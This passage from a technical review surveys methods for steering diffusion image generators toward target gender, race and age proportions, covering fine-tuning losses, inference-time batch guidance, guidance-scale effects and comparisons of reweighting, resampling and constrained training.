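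This loss alone could change far more in the image than the group. Shen and colleagues add a second loss that keeps each image similar to the one the original model generates from the same prompt and noise, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, a network trained on images without text. This second loss has its full weight if the original image already belongs to the target group, and a smaller weight, especially on the face, if the group has to change. A third loss keeps faces realistic by comparing each with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

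These losses replace the KL divergence in keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model. They compare pairs of images, so they encourage the model to turn a portrait of a man into a similar portrait of a woman. They do not guarantee that the distribution within each group stays the same.

### Gradients through the denoising steps

The losses apply to finished images, so training has to work out how the network's parameters affected each image through all the denoising steps. If $z_0$ is the finished image in compressed form, $\theta$ the parameters and $\epsilon^{(t)}$ the noise estimate at step $t$, the exact gradient has the form

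$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_t c_t\,J_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta}$$

The number $c_t$ is the weight of step $t$ in the final image. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a change at step $t$ alters the inputs to all later steps. It contains products of many derivatives and becomes extremely large for the noisiest steps. In a test with a fixed target image, 1,000 rounds of training with the exact gradient did not reduce the loss.

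Shen and colleagues replace $J_t$ with the identity matrix and $c_t$ with 1. This treats the noisy image at each step as a fixed input and gives all steps equal influence. The result is not the true gradient of the loss, so training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum, but in the same test the loss fell steadily. They also generate images in about 20 steps during training to save memory. Even so, a full run took around 48 hours on eight A100 processors.

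### Gender, race and their intersections

Shen and colleagues trained on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They used two gender groups and four racial groups, because their classifiers could not reliably distinguish all seven racial categories in the original data. Their bias score is the difference in share between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. For the test, they measured it with separate classifiers.

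| | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The columns have different maximums, so the original model's 0.21 for the eight combined groups is a very uneven distribution. Correcting gender left the race score almost unchanged, and correcting race made the gender score slightly worse. Only training on the combined groups reduced all three scores substantially. Part of the remaining scores is due to chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03 with the 60 to 160 images per prompt that the researchers generated.

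Concept Algebra, the best earlier method for gender in the comparison, reached 0.47. It also changed the images less. The CLIP features of its images had a similarity of 0.84 to those of the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.77 for Shen and colleagues' gender model and 0.67 for the model tuned on both attributes. Some of this change is unavoidable, because many of the images have to show a different person.

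The correction carried over less well to other kinds of prompt. On 40 captions with more varied styles and settings, the model tuned for both attributes had a gender bias score of 0.32, twice its score on the occupation prompts. Tuning lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.30 for race and from 0.19 to 0.14 for the combined groups. Adding similar captions, sports prompts and personal descriptions to the training prompts reduced bias for all three types, but the model then seemed more likely to blend male and female features in one face. In Smith and colleagues' language-model test, tuning on eight professions reduced bias for four of six other professions and increased it for two.

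The targets can be unequal. Shen and colleagues set a target of 25% older people (roughly 40 and over) and equal shares by gender and race. Correcting gender and race alone had lowered the older share from 20% to 15%. Adding the age target raised it to 24.8% on average, although individual occupations still varied. The researchers applied the age target within each combination of gender and race so that the model could not meet all the targets with young white women and old Black men.

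### Which parts of the model to change

Several parts of a text-to-image model can be tuned to make the correction. For gender, Shen and colleagues separately tuned the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers called an embedding, and the U-Net, which removes the noise.

| Part tuned | Gender bias | Similarity to original images |
|---|---|---|
| Five artificial words before the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 |
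| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The scores for the separate parts are almost equal, but tuning the U-Net sometimes damaged skin texture and produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender although they looked like the other. The tilting example gives reason to expect this weakness when the classifier is imperfect. It may also explain why the U-Net's images changed so little while their measured bias fell so much. The researchers recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt instead. Having people check the labels would show how much of the measured improvement is real.

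### Constrained alignment

The calibration constraint fixes an exact average. In their 2025 paper, Khalafi and colleagues set minimum averages instead, for any number of rewards $r_i$:

$$\min_q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r_i(x)]\ge b_i$$

The ideal solution is again a tilt, proportional to $p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)\exp\big(\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(x)\big)$, with the dual variables $\lambda_i$ as its parameters. In the 80/20 example, suppose the only reward is 1 for images of B and 0 otherwise, and its minimum average is 0.5. The dual variable is then $\ln4$, and the solution is the same 50/50 distribution. Like the limits for minority sets, a minimum has no effect on a group that already exceeds it.

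Training uses the same kind of loop as the minority-set method, but raises each $\lambda_i$ while its reward is below the minimum. The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign to the one its Lagrangian implies. With group labels as rewards, this loop would measure B's share directly and stop raising B's weight once the share reached the target. The relaxed training on minority sets doesn't check B's share. Smith and colleagues tested a similar algorithm in simulations. It performed about as well as CGM-relax but required one more setting, the number of model updates between changes to the dual variables.

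Khalafi and colleagues have not tested their version on group proportions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rewards for image quality and appearance. With fixed equal weights, the model improved mainly on the easy rewards, while constraints brought each reward close to its required minimum. This shows that the loop can balance several averages in a real image generator. The rewards were differentiable, so a developer targeting group proportions would have to use a classifier's probabilities rather than its hard labels.

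The same paper combines several trained models by minimising the largest divergence between the combined model and any of them. As with minority sets, the order of the distributions in the divergence matters. If one model generates only A and another only B, putting the combined model second gives an even split, while putting it first leaves no solution. The paper's experiments put it first, which suits combining two concepts in one picture, such as two objects named in separate prompts.

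### Equal distances between text embeddings

*LightFair* (2025) avoids generating images at every training step by constraining the text embeddings instead of the outputs. CLIP places texts and images in the same space, where related items lie close together. For 80 occupations, the researchers measured whether the embedding of a neutral prompt lay closer to the average image of a man or of a woman, and by how much. The larger the difference, the more the 500 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the occupation skewed toward one gender.

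The method therefore tunes the text encoder until the distances are equal. If $s_i$ is the distance from the prompt to the average image of group $i$, $\bar s$ the mean distance and $k$ the number of groups, the main loss is their standard deviation:

$$\ell=\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

Further terms keep the prompt near the images and encourage equal quality across groups. Training takes much less compute because no gradient passes through the denoising steps. *LightFair* reports less bias than earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a quarter of the training burden.

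This loss constrains group proportions less directly. A theorem in the paper shows that equal distances lead to equal group shares, but only under assumptions about how the model turns embeddings into images. The paper also reports that the denoising network amplifies differences already present in the embeddings, so small remaining differences could still affect the images. The loss is also designed for equal shares, so a 75/25 target would need a rule for translating proportions into unequal distances.

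To protect image quality, *LightFair* uses the original encoder early in generation and the tuned encoder only in the later part. The switch has to come before the image's group is settled, because after that the tuned encoder can do little to change it.

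## Correcting group proportions during image generation

A developer can also leave the base model's weights unchanged and correct the denoising steps. One copy of the model can then produce different group proportions, for example 25% group B for one user and 50% for another. Rejection sampling can also do this, but it discards surplus images of group A, while the methods in this section turn some of the images that would have shown group A into images of group B.

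### Guidance acts on one image, proportions belong to a batch

Guidance adds a gradient to the score to make an image more likely to have some property. This works for a smile or a hat, but a single image has no group proportions, so no gradient can push it towards a 50/50 split. Pushing every image strongly towards one group would produce only images of that group.

A push of exactly the right strength would work in principle. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models*, give the term to add to the score when each finished image $x_0$ should become more or less common in proportion to a weight $\omega(x_0)$:

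$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[\omega(x_0)\mid x_t\big]$$

The average is over the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$. In the 80/20 example, a weight of 4 for B and 1 for A gives the same correction as exponential tilting, and half of the outputs become B. But a weight of 4 produces an even split only if the model starts at 20% B. For a prompt that starts at 10% B, the same weight gives 31%, and for one that starts at 50%, it gives 80%. The developer therefore has to know each prompt's proportions in advance.

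For real images the average is also intractable, so guidance methods usually compute the weight of the average clean image instead. The error is largest at high noise, when many clean images are still possible, so the same researchers weaken the guidance there. In their setting, the guidance has 90% of its full strength at $a=0.95$ but only 3% at $a=0.60$. In their main test, the guidance raised a human-preference score. If used to correct group proportions, this schedule would suppress the correction at the intermediate noise levels where generation mostly determines an image's group.

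Counting the groups in a half-finished batch is difficult for the same reason. In the one-pixel example, the best estimate of the clean image is about −0.6 for every image that is still nearly pure noise. A classifier that separates the groups at 0 would put all of these images in A, although 20% of them will become B. Even at $a=0.60$, a typical noisy image of B has an estimate of −0.13, so the classifier would put it in A too.

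### Matching the average of a batch

Parihar and colleagues (2024) read the proportions from the network's internal features rather than from an estimated image. Tiwary and colleagues describe the method, called Balancing Act, and compare it with their own. It uses the output of the narrowest layer in the denoising U-Net, which earlier research found to reflect the content of the image. A small predictor takes these features $h_1,\dots,h_N$ for a batch of $N$ images and outputs the batch's group proportions $\hat p$. During generation, the method changes the features to bring $\hat p$ closer to the target $T$:

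$$h_i\;\leftarrow\;h_i-\gamma\,\nabla_{h_i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p,T)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the guidance, and the comma means that the order of the two distributions is unspecified. Training the predictor requires labelled images from the model's training data. The developer runs the deterministic sampler backwards on each image to find the features that image would have at each noise level.

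Every image receives the gradient of the same batch error, so if B is too rare, the method pushes all the images towards B, even those that already look like B. When $\hat p$ is an average of each image's probabilities, the push on an image's log-odds is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its probability of being B. An image with a probability of 50% receives about 13 times the push of one with 2%, so ambiguous images move most. But the average can reach 50% with every image at 50%, so ten ambiguous faces would give the same loss as five clear images of each group. An auditor who computed the fairness discrepancy from average probabilities, as Tiwary and colleagues do, would miss this failure too.

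On a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity faces, Balancing Act reduced the fairness discrepancy for gender from 0.178 to 0.049. With two groups, these scores put each group's share about 13 and 3.5 percentage points from an even split. A variant that guided each image separately reduced the discrepancy only to 0.113. Batch guidance increased the time per image from 1.7 to 9.4 seconds and memory use from 3.2 to 7.4 GB. Tiwary and colleagues found that batch guidance worked less well with small batches, probably because a few images give a poor estimate of the proportions.

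Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, avoid judging half-finished images by finishing the batch before they correct it. They treat generation as an optimal-control problem, in which small adjustments along a path should bring its end point close to a goal. Each image $i$ gets an adjustment $u_i(t)$ at every denoising step, and the method minimises

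$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,T)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\int\lVert u_i(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

where $\hat p$ is the average of an attribute classifier's probabilities over the finished images. The second term penalises large adjustments, which keeps the images close to those the base model would have produced. The method repeats four steps:

1. Generate the batch with the current adjustments, which start at zero. The sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise leads to the same image unless the adjustments change.
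2. Classify the finished images and compute how a small change in each one would affect the batch error.
3. Carry these gradients back through the denoising steps to find $\nu_i(t)$, the effect of a small change at time $t$ on the final error.
4. Replace each adjustment with $\xi u_i(t)-\eta\,\nu_i(t)$, where $\xi$ is slightly below 1 and $\eta$ is a step size.

The images affect one another only in step 2, which averages the classifier's outputs across them. The method needs a differentiable classifier but no training of its own. Each round takes as much computation as three or four ordinary generations, so the usual ten rounds take 30 to 40 times as much as one ordinary generation. Memory use grows with batch size, from 3.9 GB for 32 small CIFAR-100 images to 29.5 GB for 256.

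The main test used a diffusion model trained on FFHQ faces, with equal group shares as the target. The table gives the total variation distance from that target. The middle column shows results for particle guidance, which applies the same batch loss to estimates of the clean images during a single generation.

| Attribute | Uncorrected | Particle guidance | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2 groups | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
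| Age, 3 groups | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Race, 4 groups | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| All three combined, 24 groups | 0.566 | 0.444 | 0.112 |

Both corrected columns use the same loss, so the difference between them supports working from finished images. Optimal control also worked with unequal targets and with a flow-matching model, where it reduced total variation for race from 0.57 to 0.024.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The same classifier steers the images and assigns them to groups in the evaluation, so the scores do not reflect its mistakes. Luan and colleagues also chose the settings for each target based on the total variation those settings produced, and a user with a new target would have to repeat that search.

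The gender score of 0.005 is lower than the 0.013 or so that a perfectly balanced generator would usually get by chance with 960 independent images. The method scores lower because it balances every batch of 20, so the images in a batch are not independent. The batch has to be large enough to represent the target. For equal shares, results were best at about five images per group. With 100 classes and batches of 256, total variation fell only from 0.186 to 0.141.

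### Giving each image a target group

Tiwary and colleagues start from the group-weighted score, in which the majority has too much weight. The base model provides only this weighted average, not the separate group scores, so they cannot simply reset the weights to 0.5. Their method, Score Guidance, instead assigns the half-finished images to groups in the target proportions and pulls each image towards its group.

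In a batch of ten with a 50/50 target for gender, the text version uses CLIP to compare each estimated clean image with the phrase "a male person". It assigns the five most similar to the male group and the other five to the female group. The assignment depends only on the ranking, so blurring can make all the estimates lean towards the majority without affecting it, as long as their order is right. In the 80/20 example, about three images in ten have to change group. During a chosen part of the denoising process, the method repeatedly changes the network's internal features to make each image more similar to its group's phrase.

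The other version uses example pictures, eight per group by default. It runs them backwards through the sampler and averages their estimated clean images at each noise level, which gives an anchor $\bar e$ for the group. If an image's own estimate $\hat x_0$ is more than a distance $r$ from its anchor, the method moves it to that distance:

$$\hat x_0\;\leftarrow\;\bar e+r\,\frac{\hat x_0-\bar e}{\lVert\hat x_0-\bar e\rVert}$$

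In practice, the method also makes this change through the internal features. Tiwary and colleagues prove for a simplified version that the average of the generated images lies within $r$ of the group's true average. The theorem does not guarantee variety, because identical copies of the average face would also satisfy it. With one example picture per group, the generated images became very similar, with a variety score of 0.15 compared with 0.61 without correction. The fairness discrepancy for gender was 0.241, worse than without correction. With eight pictures, the variety score was 0.64.

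The table gives the fairness discrepancy from equal shares. The first three rows are for the CelebA-HQ model and the last two for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Test | Uncorrected | Text | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Race (black, white) | 0.334 | 0.093 | 0.024 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.251 | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| Gender, "doctor" | 0.355 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Gender, "firefighter" | 0.235 | 0.072 | 0.056 |

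Neither version needs training. One takes 2.4 times as long as ordinary generation and the other 7.5 times, but the paper's table and body differ on which is slower. It is probably the text version, since it makes more updates per step and needs gradients through CLIP.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, also assign images to groups, but they repeat the assignment at every step. Their method does not use labelled images or example pictures of the groups. It relies on SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, places images and texts in one space. SigLIP 2 is unreliable on blurred estimates, so the researchers train a small network, called an adapter, to predict the SigLIP 2 embedding of the finished image from the generator's internal features. For training, they add noise to ordinary images and compare the adapter's prediction with the embedding of the clean original.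 They train the adapter once per generator, and it then works for any attribute a user can describe.

The user supplies a sentence for each group, such as "a photo of an old person", and usually a neutral one, such as "a photo of a person". The direction $\Delta_k$ from the neutral sentence to the sentence for group $k$ represents that group. An image's score $S_{ik}$ is high if its predicted embedding $m_i$ points in that direction:

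$$S_{ik}=\langle m_i,\Delta_k\rangle,\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i S_{i\pi(i)}$$

The assignment $\pi$ must give each group its target number of images. For two groups, this again means ranking the batch. With more groups, Tiwary and colleagues fill one group after another, whereas this method finds the assignment with the highest total score. Each image then receives the gradient of its score for its assigned group. A second term counteracts the tendency of guided faces to look alike. To compute it, the method adds noise to the estimated image, denoises it and measures how much the predicted embedding changes. The embedding changes little for typical images, so the term favours less typical ones.

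D'Audiffret and colleagues ran the three methods on the same CelebA-HQ model. The table gives the fairness discrepancy, with FID for the gender test in the last column.

| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses | FID, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.257 | 0.606 | 0.666 | 54.9 |
| Balancing Act | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 50.1 |
| Score Guidance, example pictures | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.075 | 64.7 |
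| Debias Anything | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 50.0 |

The new runs confirm that Score Guidance balances the groups, but not that it improves image quality. Its FID for gender was 34.6 in the original paper. D'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the two papers used different reference images. But the uncorrected model and Balancing Act have almost the same FID in both papers, so this explanation works only if the reference images in the original paper were different for Score Guidance than for the baselines. The discrepancy scores also vary between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are safe. For eyeglasses, the uncorrected model scored 0.251 in one paper and 0.666 in another, which would mean that 32% or 3% of the faces wear them.

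On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with occupation prompts, Debias Anything lowered the discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. A gender discrepancy of 0.200 corresponds to a 64/36 split. In the same comparison, the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues reached 0.050 for gender and 0.198 for race but stayed at 0.746 for age. Some failures came from the base model. For example, it rarely produces male nurses, and guidance could not easily make it do so. Steering one attribute could also change another. On CelebA, correcting the share of faces with eyeglasses changed the gender proportions. Debias Anything needs no labels, but it depends on SigLIP 2's associations with words such as "old", including any bias in them.

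### Learning or updating a multiplier

*Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints* presents DualScore, which learns the correction before generation and then adds it to the base model's score. Like calibration by fine-tuning, it looks for the distribution closest to the base model in KL divergence that satisfies a constraint. Here the constraint applies to an attribute $y$ that may depend on the image $x$ only by chance, such as a property that a photograph makes likely but does not settle. If the corrected model comes first in the divergence, the solution is

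$$q(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(y)\mid x]\big)$$

The dual variable $\lambda$ is now a function of the attribute instead of a single number, and DualScore represents it with a neural network.

Suppose the labels come from the error-prone classifier in the measurement example, which labels 27% of the 80/20 model's outputs as B and would label 52.5% as B after an even split. With $\lambda=0$ for label A, the constraint requires $\lambda=1.63$ for label B, and B's true share becomes 50%. A simpler correction, which weights each label by its target share divided by its current share and then averages these weights for each image, would raise B's true share to only 38%. According to the paper's lay summary, simpler corrections can give wrong results when attributes are noisy.

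DualScore needs training for each new constraint, but not for each batch. During generation, the extra computation is evaluating the correction at each step. The tests include fairness constraints on pretrained image models.

*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* updates the multiplier $\lambda$ while generating a batch. At each step, the sampler estimates the clean samples, averages how far they violate the constraint, and raises or lowers $\lambda$ accordingly. The score network must be specially trained to take $\lambda$ as an input, which existing image generators lack. The paper tests the method on a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, wireless networks and investment portfolios, but not on images. Applying it to group proportions would also require a reliable count of each group in half-finished images. The classifier from the one-pixel example would at first classify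 no samples as B, so the sampler would raise $\lambda$ too far.

### How the guidance scale undoes a correction

Even a model with balanced outputs can become unbalanced when a user changes the guidance scale. In *Stay Fair!*, Kim and colleagues divide the total bias at scale $w$ into two parts:

$$\text{guidance bias}=Q_w-Q_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad \text{model bias}=Q_{\mathrm{ref}}-T$$

Here $Q_w$ is a group's share of the outputs at scale $w$, $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its share at a reference scale $w_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $T$ is its target share, all for the same prompt. The reference scale is 1 for an ordinary model, which in this convention means following the prompt without extra guidance. For a debiased model, it is the scale at which the developer corrected the proportions. If guidance lowers group B's share from 20% to 10% and the target is 50%, the model bias is −30 percentage points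 and the guidance bias is −10. When the two biases have opposite signs, removing only the guidance bias can make the total bias worse.

Kim and colleagues derive a condition under which guidance leaves the group proportions unchanged. Guidance multiplies the density of each image by $f(x)^w$, where $f$ measures how well the image fits the prompt. A group's new share is therefore proportional to its old share times the average of $f^w$ within the group. If $f$ has the same distribution in every group, these averages are equal at every guidance scale $w$, and the shares stay constant. They call this condition Strong Demographic Parity, a term from research on fair classifiers.

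Equal averages of $f$ are not enough, as the 80/20 example shows. The table gives B's share at four scales, where a scale of 0 means no guidance.

| Values of $f$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B | 20% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5 for A; 0.2 or 0.8 equally often for B | 20% | 20% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 equally often for both | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, both groups average 0.5, but high guidance scales favour the images of B that fit the prompt very well. The theorem describes guidance's target distribution at each noise level, but the sampler does not follow this distribution exactly. A second theorem extends the result to the generated images, but only in a simplified Gaussian setting.

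### Keeping the proportions constant

Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, changes only the guidance. One version is for classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier supplies $f$. During the classifier's training, an additional loss pairs its outputs for images from different groups at similar noise levels and penalises the differences, which makes the distributions of $f$ more similar across groups. This requires group labels and a new classifier, but not a new diffusion model.

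On CelebA, Kim and colleagues varied the guidance scale from 0 to 13 and measured the gap between the highest and lowest share of women. StayFair reduced this gap from 20.6 to 3.5 points for the condition "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 points for "blond hair", which is more closely associated with gender. Two existing methods for training fairer classifiers left gaps of 11 to 12 points for "smiling" and 29 to 33 points for "blond hair".

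In classifier-free guidance, $f$ is only implicit, so StayFair changes the null prompt, the empty text whose score the sampler subtracts. It shifts the embedding $E(\varnothing)$ of this prompt along a direction between two groups:

$$E(\varnothing_y)=E(\varnothing)+\alpha(y)\,\frac{E(a^+)-E(a^-)}{\lVert E(a^+)-E(a^-)\rVert}$$

Here $a^+$ and $a^-$ are words such as "male" and "female", and $\alpha(y)$ sets the size of the shift for prompt $y$.

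A simplified calculation explains why this can work. If the prompt changes the images within both groups to the same degree, guidance at scale $w$ turns the odds of B into

$$\frac{(\text{odds of B with the prompt})^{w}}{(\text{odds of B with the null prompt})^{w-1}}$$

Suppose group B makes up 20% of the images generated with the prompt and 50% of those generated with the null prompt. A guidance scale of 2 then lowers B's share from 20% to 6%. If the null prompt also produces 20% B, the share stays at 20% at every scale. Kim and colleagues likewise observed less amplification when the two shares were similar.

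This also helps to explain why image generators exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues found that guidance left the proportions unchanged for prompts that gave about 61% women on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2, which suggests that the null prompt mostly produces women. In the simplified calculation, if the null prompt gives 62% women, a prompt that gives 55% women without extra guidance gives only 34% at a scale of 4. On FLUX.2, guidance increased the majority's share for 96.2% of the tested prompts about mostly male jobs, but only 39.6% of those about mostly female jobs. Shifting the null prompt towards "male" moved the proportion that guidance leaves unchanged to 50% and reduced the difference in amplification between male and female majorities.

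To choose $\alpha(y)$, StayFair searches for the value that gives almost the same proportions at the lowest and highest scales. This requires many test images for each prompt. A faster version generates only five images at each of the two scales and looks up a value that worked for prompts with similar proportions. Once $\alpha$ is known, guiding an ordinary model takes no more computation than before, because the new null prompt replaces the old one.

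In a test on Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary guidance gave an average range of 9.9 points. The lookup, which needs less compute than the full search, reduced it to 8.6 points for prompts outside its table, and the full search reduced it to 7.8. The average distance from a 50/50 split fell from 38.8 points to 35.8 with the lookup and 34.4 with the full search. Across four racial groups, the full search reduced the range from 20.2 to 16.0 points. On FLUX.2, it reduced the range for gender from 15.9 to 8.4 points across 33 occupations, and automatic scores for image quality and prompt alignment barely changed. But the worst distance from an even split, averaged over occupations, fell only from 44.3 to 36.0 points. Constant proportions can still be very unequal, so these models would also need a correction for model bias.

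For a model that already has such a correction, StayFair keeps the noise estimate from the debiased model at its reference scale and adds balanced guidance for the remaining difference:

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{StayFair}}=\epsilon_{\mathrm{fair}}(x_t,y)+(w-w_{\mathrm{ref}})\big(\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing_y)\big)$$

At the reference scale, the second term is zero and the debiased model's output is unchanged. At other scales, each step needs at least one extra network evaluation, because the debiased model's own estimate still uses the ordinary null prompt.

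Kim and colleagues tested this on Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was debiased at a guidance scale of 7.5. When the scale varied from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women for each occupation had an average range of 19.3 points. StayFair reduced this range to 9.4 points and lowered the worst total bias by 3.1 points. For a second model, debiased by editing its attention layers, StayFair reduced the range from 13.2 to 7.6 points. Debiasing across several scales, or training a separate model for each scale, left larger ranges than StayFair for both models.

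Part of the remaining variation may be chance. If each share comes from 100 independent images, a model that generates women exactly 50% of the time at all five scales would still produce shares with a range of about 12 points. Using the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this range.

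## Where constraints, reweighting and resampling agree and differ

Constrained training, reweighting and resampling ask a developer for different things, but under ideal conditions they train the same model. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the average denoising losses on images of groups A and B. In the 80/20 example, ordinary training minimises $0.8L_A+0.2L_B$. The three corrections minimise

$$\begin{aligned}\text{reweighting:}\quad & 0.8\times0.625\,L_A+0.2\times2.5\,L_B=0.5L_A+0.5L_B\\ \text{resampling:}\quad & 0.5L_A+0.5L_B\\ \text{constraint, }\lambda=0.6\text{:}\quad & (0.8L_A+0.2L_B)+0.6L_B=1.6\,(0.5L_A+0.5L_B)\end{aligned}$$

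The factor of 1.6 does not change which network has the lowest loss, so all three methods learn the score of the same 50/50 mixture if the groups are separate, the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough.

A constraint is thus a way to find the weights. Dividing the constrained loss by $1+\lambda$ gives each image of A a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and each image of B a weight of $(0.2+\lambda)/(0.2+0.2\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.6$, these are again 0.625 and 2.5. A developer who knows the group shares can get the same weights by division. The constraint is more useful to someone who has a set of B images but no labels for the main collection, although the right bound is then hard to choose.

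The training loop of Khalafi and colleagues also resamples, because it draws a minority batch at every step. With a main batch of 128 and a minority batch of 64, about 90 of the 192 images come from B, or 47%. If the loss averages over each batch, an image in the minority batch needs only 1.2 times the weight of one in the main batch. The effective sample size is 99% of the images used, compared with 64% for reweighting. For a 99/1 collection, it is 89% with constrained training and 4% with reweighting. Constrained training therefore avoids most of the noise that An and colleagues blame for the failures of reweighting.

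Even in this ideal case, reweighting and resampling keep their weights fixed, while constrained training changes $\lambda$ as it goes. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* points out that the network can end up blending the different targets it was trained toward as $\lambda$ changed. In its wireless test, such training became competitive only after an extra stage that froze the multiplier and kept training the network. The image experiments had no such stage, but a developer could add one by running the loop until $\lambda$ settles and then finishing with fixed weights.

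Selecting or tilting the outputs of a model that has perfectly learned an 80/20 distribution also produces the same 50/50 distribution. With real data and networks, the methods can give different results.

### Too few minority images

If a collection has 8,000 images of A and 2,000 of B, each image of B must count four times as much as an image of A for the groups to have equal weight. Reweighting and oversampling spread the extra weight evenly over all 2,000. Constrained training puts it on the minority set, which may be much smaller. If that set contains only 200 of the 2,000 images, each of the 200 counts 31 times as much as any other image, and together they supply 78% of B's half of the mixture. Half of the model's output may then show B, but most of those images may be variations on the same 200 photographs.

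Selecting finished images avoids this extra repetition. The base model trained on each image of B no more often than on each image of A, so selection does not increase the risk of memorisation.

Changing the weights cannot add variety to a small group, but training on altered copies of the images sometimes helps. On CIFAR100-LT, where class resampling made FID worse, Qin and colleagues improved it from 7.38 to 6.16 with adaptive augmentation, which also gives the network information about which alterations were made. Adding their class-balancing loss lowered FID further, to 5.81. Another augmentation method, DiffAug, raised FID from 7.38 to 9.19.

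### Mislabelled groups

Suppose the group labels come from the error-prone classifier in the measurement example. Reweighting or resampling until the labels are evenly split gives a model whose outputs are only 36% true B, the same share we get by selecting outputs with these labels.

Constrained training can do worse if the developer takes the minority set from the images labelled B, about 30% of which are really A. If the errors are random, so that the mislabelled images look like any other images of A, the divergence from this set to the uncorrected model is only 0.59 nats, because the model already covers both groups in the set. This is already below a bound of $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the constraint has no effect and B stays at 20%. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.6 instead would raise B to 39%.

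The result is different if the classifier makes its mistakes on a recognisable kind of image, such as men with long hair. The images labelled A and those labelled B are then separate groups, so the equivalence holds for the labels, and constrained training also gives 36% true B. Weights estimated from a reference set, as in the method of Choi and colleagues, avoid this problem because they do not use group labels.

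### Limited network capacity

When a network is too small to fit both groups exactly, reweighting and resampling still minimise the same loss, so the best network is the same for both methods. Constrained training would agree with them if $\lambda$ were 0.6, but its loop raises $\lambda$ when the network renders B badly. The group that is harder to learn then gets more training, but its share can rise well above the target.

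Vérine and colleagues take this idea further with min-max training. At each noise level, the network trains only on the group that currently has the higher loss. A running average of the losses keeps the choice from switching with every batch. The method is meant to equalize quality across groups. It does not control how often each group appears, so it needs rejection sampling to reach chosen target proportions.

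### A base model with poor minority images

Selecting or tilting by group label changes how often a group appears, but doesn't change what the images within that group look like. If 10% of a model's images of A and 30% of its images of B have visible flaws, 14% of its outputs are flawed when the split between A and B is 80/20, and 20% are flawed when it is 50/50. A correction during training could reduce the flaws in B, because the network would train more on that group. It could also make the flaws worse if there are too few images of B to learn from.

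Using a classifier's confidence in the tilt instead of its yes-or-no label can accidentally change the distribution within a group. In the tilt that Smith and colleagues use, $e^{\alpha h(x)}$, all images labeled B get the same factor when $h$ is a yes-or-no label. If $h$ is instead the classifier's confidence that the image shows B, images that look typical of the group get a larger factor than unusual ones.

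Suppose half of the B images in the 80/20 example are typical, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are unusual, with a confidence of 0.6. All A images have a confidence of 0.05. The table shows the effect of tilting until the average of $h$ is 0.5.

| $h(x)$ | Share of B | Typical images within B |
|---|---|---|
| Before tilting | 20% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no label | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence | 57% | 68% |

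The version that uses the classifier's confidence misses the target and makes the group look more uniform. For perceived gender, it would favour the most conventionally masculine and feminine faces. Methods that send gradients through the classifier cannot use hard labels, so they need a separate check on variety within each group.

### What each method requires

| Method | Needs | User sets | Training cost | Cost per image | Can the target change later? |
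|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by group | Group labels | Weights | As usual | As usual | After retraining |
| Time-dependent density ratio | Reference set | Contents of the reference set | An extra classifier and about 30% more time per batch | As usual | After retraining with a new set |
| Resampling the data | Group labels | Shares | As usual | As usual | After retraining |
| Constrained training | A minority set per group | Bounds or a penalty | An extra batch per group | As usual | After retraining |
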